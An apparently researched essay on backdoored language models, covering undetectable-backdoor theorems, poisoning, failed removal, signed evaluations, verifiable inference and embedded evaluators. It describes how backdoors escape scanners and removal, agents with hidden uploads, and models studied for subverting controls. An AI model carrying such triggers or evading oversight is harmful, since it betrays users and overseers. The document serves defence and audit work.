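The first theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to any classifier and assumes that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography rests on this assumption. The developer adds a small circuit that treats part of each input as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the classifier's decision. A tester without the key can't forge a signature, so no feasible amount of testing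 will find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the circuit, because the construction doesn't hide it.

Two further theorems cover an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. They apply to networks with a single hidden layer of random features, using either cosine functions or ReLUs (functions that replace negative numbers with zero). The developer trains honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used to create the features. The proof for cosine networks assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are infeasible to solve. These problems also underlie newer forms of encryption. The proof for ReLU networks assumes the same of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in random data.

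Neither theorem covers an ordinary language model, which has many layers and is trained for a long time. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to language models, but it also assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes that technique as still impractical.

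*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to plant a backdoor in a large class of deep feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers in one direction. The weights of the backdoored and honest models have nearly the same probability distribution, so an inspector with all the weights and unlimited computing power still couldn't reliably tell them apart. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to unusually similar outputs. This is far more limited than making an agent leak passwords, but the result rules out any general promise that a good enough scanner will find every backdoor.

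These attackers construct the weights or choose the random numbers. An attacker who only poisons training data has less control. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is both effective and infeasible for others to learn. If the model learns the rule from 1,000 examples labeled as triggered or normal, a defender with 1,000 similar labeled examples could learn it by running the same training procedure. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn, the attacker's training can't learn it either.

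Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. Both attacker and defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard rule. However, the defender needs examples already labeled as triggered, which the engineer doesn't have. The theorem covers reconstructing the rule from such examples, which Kaneko explicitly separates from detecting or removing a backdoor. The theorem could help after an incident, when investigators have collected inputs that set off the backdoor.

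### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Converting a pickle file to safetensors removes any code in it, even code nobody knows is there. A similar way to clean out learned behavior would make undetectable backdoors much less worrying.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that, for some simple tasks, backdoors can be removed without being detected. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

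One of their examples is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose the numbers wrap around at 100, and the user wants 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks for 17 + 40, which is 57, and 25 − 40, which wraps around to 85. The user then asks for 57 + 85, which wraps around to 42, the right answer, without ever asking the program to add 17 and 25. Each attempt involves three calculations, so it goes wrong at most about 39% of the time. If the user repeats the process with many random numbers, the most common answer will almost certainly be correct.

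This works because the answer to one addition problem is related in known ways to the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for prediction tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs assume something about the task but don't require trust in the model. The methods need only the model's answers, so they can remove backdoors that no one could detect.

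Nobody has found such a structure for writing emails or running software tools. An engineer can't replace a request for a poem with several random requests and combine the replies into the right poem. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for real models.

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor with more training, but standard safety training did not reliably remove Anthropic's sleeper-agent backdoors. Matsuoka reports that a later technique, targeted latent adversarial training, improved removal. The 2022 theorems show that training can also be blocked. A developer can rebuild any neural network at a similar size so that it gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. Training such a network wouldn't remove a backdoor, though an engineer might notice that the training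 had no effect.

Cutting out the part of a model that reacts to the trigger may not remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* tested this on models that switch language after a trigger. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but turning them off rarely stopped the switch. Other features, in the main stream of information that passes between layers, could suppress it. Similarly, after Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A small edit built from the recovered trigger token did remove it, but that requires finding the token first.

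Filtering out a backdoor's trigger phrase may not disable the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful responses.

Converting a pickle file removes any code in it, but no equivalent step removes a backdoor from a language model. A converter can separate code from weights because they are different things in the file, whereas the weights that contain a backdoor also contain the abilities the engineer wants. The closest substitute is to discard the suspect weights and fine-tune a model from a more trusted source, using data the company has checked. This removes anything the unknown uploader planted, but not a backdoor already in the replacement model.

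## Tying a test result to the exact weights

Most engineers will rely partly on results that others have published, such as a benchmark score on a model page or a laboratory's safety report, instead of running all of these tests and scans themselves. These results usually identify the model only by name, so the reader can't check that they came from the downloaded weights, or that a company offering the model online uses those same weights.

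### One name, many systems

A claim such as "model M refuses harmful requests" has two parts, according to Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. One is that somebody tested a particular system and it refused. The other is that people who use the name M later will get that system. Write i for the name, c for an occasion on which someone uses it, and r(i, c) for the system they get. The name is stable over a set of occasions C if

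r(i, c) is the same system for every c in C

Ristea and Mavroudis call the claim unbound if the name isn't stable. The claim may be true of the system the testers used, but nobody can tell which system that was.

A model can change under the same name without any dishonesty. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had tested the model a week earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

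Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how often such changes might occur. From March 11 to May 10, 2026, they repeatedly sent OpenAI's service the same prompt, with the same settings and from the same account. Each reply came with a "system fingerprint", a code that OpenAI had documented as identifying the configuration behind the reply. They collected 69,600 replies under six model names, and every name had many fingerprints, including 223 for GPT-4.1. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o that users might expect never to change, had 37, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of its replies.

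This shows that an outsider can't use the fingerprint to confirm that the system answering is still the one that was tested. OpenAI may not have changed the weights 37 times. It hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a different server or a software update might be enough to produce a new one.

An engineer who has downloaded the weights is in a better position, because a file's hash identifies its exact contents. If a laboratory published the hash next to its score, the engineer could check that the file is the same. The engineer would still have to trust that the laboratory ran the test on that file, or repeat the test. Repeating it isn't always possible, because some auditors keep their questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and some tests are too expensive to run twice.

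### Running the test inside protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected part of a computer that can prove which program it ran. The processor encrypts the environment's memory, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or interfere with it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check what is running inside. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report containing this number and a hash of the code and settings the environment started with. The signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

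Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use such reports to connect a test result to a model. They assume that the developer won't show anyone the weights and that the auditor won't show the developer the test. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. A new environment starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a report linking the key to that software.
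3. The developer and the auditor check the report. They then send in the model and the test, encrypted so that only this environment can read them.
4. The environment runs the test in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't tamper with the record.
5. The environment hashes the model and the test, and the hardware signs a record that links the hashes to the result. The environment publishes the record in a public log and shuts down.

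The record has roughly this form:

record = Sign(software, hash(model), hash(test code and data), result)

The signature must cover the test result, because otherwise somebody could attach a better score to a genuine record. The paper's text describes it that way, but its pseudocode lists only the two hashes as signed items.

The same hardware can then serve the model to users. A new environment compares the hash of the weights it has loaded with the hash in the log, and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record of the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result. A user can therefore check that the test result came from these weights and that the same weights produced the answer.

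Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 quantized to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, news summaries and toxic requests. The enclave couldn't use a graphics card, so it generated only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics card without protection. They report that it cost 21.7 times as much as the graphics card, but their prices of $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens imply a factor of about 48. The 21.7 figure is the factor for an ordinary processor without the protection.

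The quantized model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the 16-bit version on the graphics card got 58.9%. Lower precision explains only part of the gap. The two setups also had different limits on text length, and the quantized model gave some answers the scoring program couldn't read. Excluding those answers, its accuracy was 57.4%. Chance matters too, since the 4-bit model scored 48.6% and 52.6% in two runs outside the protected environment.

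Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. Nvidia now makes graphics cards with a protected mode, which slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7% and one with 70 billion hardly at all, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Schnabl and colleagues had also expected trouble with models too large for one card. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup that encrypts the links between several cards, so the protection covers all of them. The outsider gets one report on the processor and another on the graphics hardware. The slowdown is no longer a good reason for a large laboratory to leave its test results unsigned.

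### Whom the engineer still has to trust

The engineer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, because anyone with the manufacturer's signing key could sign a false record. In the prototype, Amazon both supplied the hardware and ran the data center. Researchers have broken into several kinds of protected environment, for example by tampering with the way a computer addresses its memory. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a scheme that lets several parties verify what a model did with their data. The scheme assumes an honest manufacturer and does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing.

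Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so readers can choose which signature to believe. This makes a forged result easier to expose. But it also gives attackers more places to steal the weights or the questions, since a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware would be enough.

The engineer also depends on the auditor when the test is secret, because the hash proves that the questions stayed the same but doesn't show what they were. The developer might also run the test several times and publish only the best score. A log of every run would expose this, if nobody could keep a run out of it.

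### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. The security comes from mathematics, so nobody has to trust a manufacturer. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied such proofs to benchmarks. The developer publishes three things:

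(Π, H(W), (1/N) × Σ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ, W)|)

H(W) is the hash of the weights. The last item is the average error over N questions, where yᵢ is the correct answer to question xᵢ and f(xᵢ, W) is the model's answer. Π is the proof that weights with this hash produced this error. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the developer can later prove that the same weights gave a user a particular answer. South and colleagues demonstrated this only on small models, such as a classifier of handwritten digits and a small language model.

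Making the proof takes much more computation than checking it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the developer has to account for every intermediate number in the calculation. A common technique called sumcheck is used to verify the huge sums in a language model. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds, so a million terms take about 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a developer who has cheated is overwhelmingly likely to fail at least one. This leaves the verifier little to do, but the developer still has to process all the terms.

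Costs have fallen quickly. The figures below come from different hardware and cover different tasks, so they show only the rough scale.

| System | What it proves | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (October 2026) | Most of one pass over 512 tokens, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |
| Sable (November 2026) | 4,096 tokens, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds |
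| FlashProve (November 2026) | One new token after a 1,024-token prompt, 400 billion weights | 58.8 seconds |

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is close to a proof of evaluation, since it certifies how well a fixed set of weights does on inputs that an auditor chooses. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that, without provable inference, users can't tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, has an overhead of 70 to 95 times what running the model takes, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

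*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation itself and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. At that rate, proving the answers to 500 prompts of that size would cost $32 and take 13 hours on one graphics card. Proving 10,000 would cost $640 and take almost 11 days, and checking the proofs would take another two days on one processor core. A laboratory could afford this for an important release. The proofs gradually leak the weights, so Sable doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep them secret, but the leak doesn't matter for an open-weight model.

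Some methods take less time than a full proof but give weaker assurance. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the developer commits to the whole calculation and then proves randomly chosen parts. In one experiment, this took 22% of the time of a full proof, but a single false part had only an 11.1% chance of being checked. That is poor protection for one important answer, but it works better against a developer who cheats on every prompt, since 40 independent checks would catch at least one false part with probability 1 − 0.889^40, or about 99%.

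In *Maverick* (2026), the user's computer checks the server's arithmetic as the answer arrives, and the server does no extra work. The user stores 3.3 gigabytes for a model whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes.

### Why a result doesn't carry over to another version

A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, and ordinary AI arithmetic doesn't provide one. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics cards add many numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the number of users being served.

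Solberg therefore converts the model to a version that uses only whole numbers, and the proof covers only that version. In a sample of Wikipedia text, the two versions of the 32-billion-weight model had the same first choice for the next token (a word or word fragment) at 86.3% of positions. If each position matched independently at that rate, a 20-token reply would be identical only about 5% of the time (0.863^20 ≈ 0.05). Song (2026) tries to avoid this problem in *FlashProve-Next* with proofs for models as companies already run them, but one proof for a model with just 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

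Ordinary quantization causes the same difficulty. Schnabl and colleagues include an optional step in which the protected environment quantizes the model and signs a record linking the original model's hash to the quantized model's. This would help an engineer who can't recreate a GGUF file from the original weights. They also suggest that a developer could release the full model and use the audit of the quantized one as a valid approximation.

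The results give this some support. The 4-bit version got 56.2% of its readable multiple-choice answers right, and the 8-bit version got 57.5%. Of the 500 toxic prompts, the 4-bit version gave toxic answers to 12 and the 8-bit version to 11. But these are overall scores, and the two versions may have failed on different prompts. Two versions with nearly equal scores can still behave very differently on a rare input.

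One might hope to rule this out by showing that quantization changes the model's numbers only slightly. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in the simplest setting it picks the highest. Suppose quantization changes each score by at most ε. The leading token could lose ε while the runner-up gains ε, so the choice is certain to stay the same only if

z₁ − z₂ > 2ε

where z₁ and z₂ are the two highest scores. Suppose an agent is about to either ask for permission or delete a folder, with scores of 7.10 for "ask" and 7.04 for "delete". An error of 0.05 in each score could turn these into 7.05 and 7.09, and the agent would delete the folder. The numerical error is tiny, but the behavior is completely different. Later tokens build on the first, so the rest of the reply changes as well.

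A smaller ε makes such cases rarer, but the engineer doesn't know how close the scores are on prompts that nobody has tried. A useful ε is also hard to find, because developers usually measure the error in the weights, and small errors there can grow from layer to layer. Someone who knew the quantization method in advance could in principle train a model that behaves well before quantization and badly afterward.

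Detecting that a model has been quantized is much easier than predicting how its behavior will change. Activation-DiFR, a method from the research program MATS, uses the model's internal activity to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from two output tokens. An engineer could use such a check to learn that a hosting company isn't running the version a laboratory tested, but would then need new tests to find out how the hosted version behaves.

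A test result for the original weights applies even less after fine-tuning, because the purpose of fine-tuning is to change behavior. A signed test result for the Qwen models behind the *SilentCall* agents could be genuine and still reveal nothing about the hidden upload. Adapters and separate chat templates can also change a model's output without changing the hash of the base weights, so the signed record has to include the hashes of everything that affects the output.

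### How much a signed result adds

A signed result removes one reason to doubt a reported pass, which is that somebody may have invented it or tested a different model. The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose harmless models always pass a certain test and a share r of backdoored ones do too, so that the likelihood ratio of a genuine pass is r. Suppose also that a publisher whose backdoored model fails will falsely report a pass with probability q. The likelihood ratio of an unsigned report is then

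r + q(1 − r)

If r is 0.5 and q is 0.2, the ratio is 0.6, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a backdoor falls to about 1 in 1,700. With the same r, if the publisher can't fake the result, q is 0 and the chance falls to 1 in 2,000. If the test never triggers the backdoor, r is 1 and the ratio is 1 for any q.

If a *SilentCall* agent passes a test on requests dated 2025, signing the result would authenticate it, but the test would still not cover requests dated 2026.

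## What a signed statement about behavior would need to say

A hash or a signed test record can establish which weights somebody tested, but the tester still has to describe the result in a way that a stranger can use. The tester could start with the property claim from CoSAI's paper on signing, "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". A benchmark score fits this form, but so does "this model is safe", and a publisher could put a genuine signature on that sentence without giving anyone a way to check the claim.

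Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that what large AI companies publish about the risk of losing control of their models is too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra was writing about the most powerful models, but a model page on a hub can have the same problem.

### Seven requirements

No published standard seems to cover everything the engineer would need, but existing work states or implies seven requirements.

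1. The exact object. CoSAI suggests computing a single root hash from the manifest, so that other documents can refer to the whole model by one number. Ristea and Mavroudis list what else can affect a hosted system's behavior, including the system prompt, tools, safety filters, sampling settings, serving software and hardware. In December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualized images of minors. It remains unclear which version did so and which one xAI released as the remedy.
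2. The behavior, the inputs and the testing effort. Kaur's review of published safety results implies this requirement, since most of those results lacked the number of failures or the number of tests. The signer should also put a figure on the remaining uncertainty and name the languages, dates and topics it applies to.
3. The kinds of trigger the testers searched for. This follows from the research on scanners. Microsoft's scanner looks for fixed strings, while activation-matched finetuning is better at finding topics, so "we scanned for backdoors" could mean either. The signer should also list the kinds that nobody looked for.
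4. The training lineage. CoSAI wants a new signature whenever someone retrains, fine-tunes, quantizes or distills a model. Distilling means training a model on the output of another, called the teacher. To make the lineage traceable, the signer would have to identify the data, the base model and any teacher.
5. The attester's identity, access and independence. Every CoSAI claim names the party behind it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.
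6. The changes that void the statement. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how an audit should age. If the system is still the one the auditor certified, the certificate stands, and otherwise somebody has to repeat the audit. Without a way to tell, auditors have to test again on a fixed schedule or treat every use as a use of an uncertified system.
7. Expiry and withdrawal. CoSAI points out that a signed claim describes the model as the signer evaluated it at the time of signing. A Sigstore signature still verifies years later, even if a better scanner has found a backdoor in the meantime. The expiry date and the place to look for withdrawals therefore have to be part of the signed text.

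Two existing practices come close to the last requirement. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, gives an assessment window of February 16 to March 16. CVE, a public list of known security flaws in ordinary software, gives each flaw a number and names the affected versions. A withdrawal notice could similarly give the hash of the affected model.

### How far the comparison with software goes

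The idea of recording a model's lineage comes from ordinary software, where a build record points to source code that programmers can read and often use to rebuild the program. Ristea and Mavroudis explain how reproducible builds make rebuilding a strict test. If the same source, compiler and other components always produce the same bits, anyone can build the program and compare its hash with that of the published version. A match shows that the published program came from the published code.

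Training data is much harder to read. Suppose developers trained an 8-billion-weight model on 160 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards. That is about 120 billion words, which would take one person 4,000 years to read at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. A program can search the text much faster, but somebody has to decide what to look for. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be easy to overlook.

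Large training runs are also rarely exactly repeatable. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny rounding differences between runs can grow. A second run on the same data would normally produce different weights, and therefore a different hash, even if everyone was honest.

The comparison works better for a small fine-tune. The *SilentCall* agents were trained on about 9,000 conversations, each in two versions. At a minute per version, one person could read them all in 300 hours, and would notice the upload command almost immediately because half of the versions contained it. But a publisher who had planted a backdoor would probably show the reader a clean dataset instead.

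Researchers who work on verifying training are trying to rule out that substitution. In one approach, proof-of-learning, the developer saves snapshots of the weights during training and records which data came between them. A verifier reruns a few of these stretches and checks that each ends close to the next snapshot. The verifier can't require an exact match because of the rounding, and researchers have used that leeway to forge records.

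A zero-knowledge proof of training would be stricter but would take much more computation. If it had the same overhead as Solberg's proofs for running a model (41 to 50 times), a two-hour fine-tune would need about four days of proving, and a two-month training run would need seven or eight years on the same hardware.

Even a perfect proof would show only that a certain procedure turned certain data into these weights, not that the data was clean. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a developer can use them to hide a backdoor in some simple networks. A proof would still stop an attacker from training on poisoned data and showing inspectors a clean dataset instead. The attacker would have to hide the poison in data that other people might read.

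### Who could attest

The publisher knows the most about how a model was made and also has the most to gain from a favorable statement. An outside laboratory can download an open-weight model and test it, but normally has to rely on the publisher's account of its lineage. AI companies have recently begun to address a similar problem with their private models by letting outside evaluators work inside the company.

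The terms METR works under have changed quickly. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but made no cuts.

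On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

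METR could freely share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

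Readers therefore know how much is missing but can't weigh it. This is a loss because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, asked for the full report, and Anthropic declined. He asked again for a confidential copy in a letter of December 4, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026).

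Cotra gives a good standard for judging such arrangements. Outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but they should have to rely as little as possible on the evaluators' judgment about difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can also see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company.

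OpenAI's program gives its evaluators less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, introduced four of them: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the nonprofit's terms in useful detail:

- For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and review selected internal tests. OpenAI has to approve the staff and decides on any request for more access.
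- OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

Transluce says this isn't comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised that level of access. NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI hadn't kept the promise.

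Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their controls. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that limits on the team's access could prevent it from reaching a definite finding. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain its working conditions publicly, so readers should at least be able to tell an inconclusive result from a reassuring one.

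One of Apollo Research's terms would suit a signed statement well. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. Readers can then see which facts depend on the company's word and which the evaluators checked.

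Payment is harder to settle. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers to pay all its outside assessors and never makes payment depend on the results. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. A fixed fee removes the most obvious incentive to give a good result, but an evaluator may still favor the company in the hope of another contract.

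These arrangements cover large companies that agreed to them, and nobody will embed evaluators with the unknown uploader of a fine-tuned model. The engineer also needs less from such arrangements than the public does. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise while the developer is still training it or using it internally. The engineer will run only the finished model, so that is the right version to test, and access to the training process would mainly help confirm the model's lineage.

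A hub could also be an attester. CoSAI suggests that hubs could check publishers' claims and add their own. An attester doesn't have to run every test itself. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it estimated how dangerous they could become if someone fine-tuned them maliciously. Outside assessors reviewed the methods and results instead of repeating the expensive experiments. This can be a sensible way to divide the work, but a signed statement should make clear whether the attester ran a test or reviewed someone else's.

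### A sample statement

The statement below is invented. Marlow-8B is a fictional chat model that has 8 billion weights and can issue commands. Marlow Labs publishes it, and Northgate Testing, an outside laboratory, signs the statement.

| Line | Northgate's statement | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Object | Marlow-8B version 1.2, with the file hashes in the attached manifest, including the chat template. No custom code. We used the attached system prompt, tools, sampling settings and runtime version. | The engineer can check that the files and settings are the same. |
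| 2. Behavior | We counted any command that the user's request didn't call for, and checked commands and network traffic. | Readers know what counted as a failure. It supports nothing about false or biased answers. |
| 3. Result | No failures in 10,000 independent English requests, with one answer to each. We kept the requests secret until after the test and have now published them. | The failure rate on similar requests is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. |
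| 4. Check of the method | On another model, with a known backdoor, the same procedure caught 99 of 100 hidden uploads. | Northgate's procedure can detect this kind of failure. |
| 5. Dates | No failures in 2,400 requests, 20 for the 15th of each month from January 2027 to December 2036. | Strong evidence against a backdoor that reliably runs for a month or more at a time in those years. |
| 6. Fixed strings | Microsoft's scanner raised no flag. | Some evidence against fixed triggers that cause repetitive answers or insecure code, but very little about hidden uploads. |
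| 7. Not searched | Topics, writing styles, other languages and combinations of conditions. | No evidence about backdoors with these triggers. |
| 8. Lineage | Marlow Labs told us that it fine-tuned the base model with hash B on 20,000 examples with hash D, written by teacher model T. We read 500 of them, chosen at random, and found nothing suspicious. We did not verify the training. | Users can trace the model if someone finds a fault in B, D or T. |
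| 9. Attester | Northgate Testing. Marlow Labs paid a fixed fee in advance and could request redactions of confidential material. It requested none. | Readers can judge Northgate's independence, but not its competence. |
| 10. Void if | Anything in line 1 changes, including the quantization, adapters or tools. | The engineer knows when to test again. |
| 11. Expiry | June 30, 2027, or earlier if we post a withdrawal at the attached address. | The engineer knows how long Northgate stands behind the result. |

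The engineer can check line 1 in a few minutes and repeat the tests in lines 3, 5 and 6. Lines 8 and 9 depend on the honesty of Marlow Labs and Northgate.

Reading 500 examples may seem a token effort, but it would be quite effective against some attacks. In *SilentCall*, the smaller model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples. If 750 of Marlow's 20,000 examples contained a hidden upload, or 3.75%, the chance that a random 500 included none of them would be roughly

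(1 − 0.0375)^500 ≈ 5 × 10^−9

or about 5 in a billion. This assumes that the reader would recognize a poisoned example and that Marlow Labs handed over the data it really used. Northgate confirmed neither, and the calculation doesn't cover backdoors inherited from the base model.

Northgate also gives no overall probability that Marlow-8B has a backdoor, because it can't know which triggers real attackers choose. An engineer who thinks attackers prefer the triggers in line 7 should lower their own estimate of that probability only slightly.

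The last four lines matter when something changes. If the engineer's company decides to run a 4-bit copy, line 10 voids the statement, and the company can test the copy with Northgate's published requests. If a researcher finds a backdoor in base model B in March 2027, Northgate can search its records for B's hash and withdraw every statement about a model built on B. The engineer would learn of a withdrawal only by checking for one, so the company would need to automate that check or assign someone to do it.

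### The case for and against

The main argument for such statements is that they make a named party answerable for something definite. Nobody can disprove "Marlow-8B is safe". But if a user ran 1,000 similar requests and saw ten unrequested commands, Northgate would have to explain the discrepancy, because its bound allows fewer than one on average. CoSAI expects producers with good records to win more trust and customers. It also expects companies in regulated industries to approve models faster if software can check the claims.

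Statements with the same lines would also make models easier to compare. An engineer choosing between two models could see that one laboratory had tested future dates and the other hadn't. But the failure rates would be comparable only if the laboratories used the same requests and counted failures the same way. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, made a related point about embedded evaluators, according to EconoTimes. She said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

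The most serious objection is probably that a signed statement could give users false confidence. People in Digregorio and colleagues' survey felt much safer when a setting had "safe" in its name. A hub might reduce Northgate's eleven lines to a badge marked "behavior attested", and many users would never see line 7. Even a careful reader might remember the 0.03% and forget that it applies only to ordinary English requests. To avoid this, a hub could show the expiry date and the untested triggers next to the badge.

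Attackers can also read the statement and learn from line 7 which triggers to use in their next model. Keeping the line secret wouldn't help much, since published research on scanners already reveals most of the gaps, and honest users need the information more. Northgate can still keep its test requests secret until the test is over, so that a publisher can't train a model to pass them.

The labor and money that evaluations require are a stronger objection than the risk of helping attackers. Six people at Apollo Research will spend four months on one pilot, or two person-years. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Anthropic also acknowledges in the announcement that nobody has set standards for evaluators' access or reports. Hugging Face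 has more than 3 million models, and spending even one working day on each would take 12,000 person-years.

Small publishers would suffer most if companies began to reject every model without a full statement. A student who shares a good fine-tune can't afford to have a laboratory test it. The requirement also might not stop an attacker with money, who could pay for tests that the backdoored model was designed to pass. Companies can limit the harm to small publishers by asking for more evidence only where a failure would do serious harm. A model that summarizes public documents on an isolated machine needs far less testing than an agent with access to customers' passwords.

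The student could still fill in some lines easily, since hashing the files takes minutes and the student already knows which base model and data went into the fine-tune. For the other lines, the accurate entry may be "not tested". An engineer who received such a statement would have no new evidence that the model behaves well, but would know which tests to run before using it.
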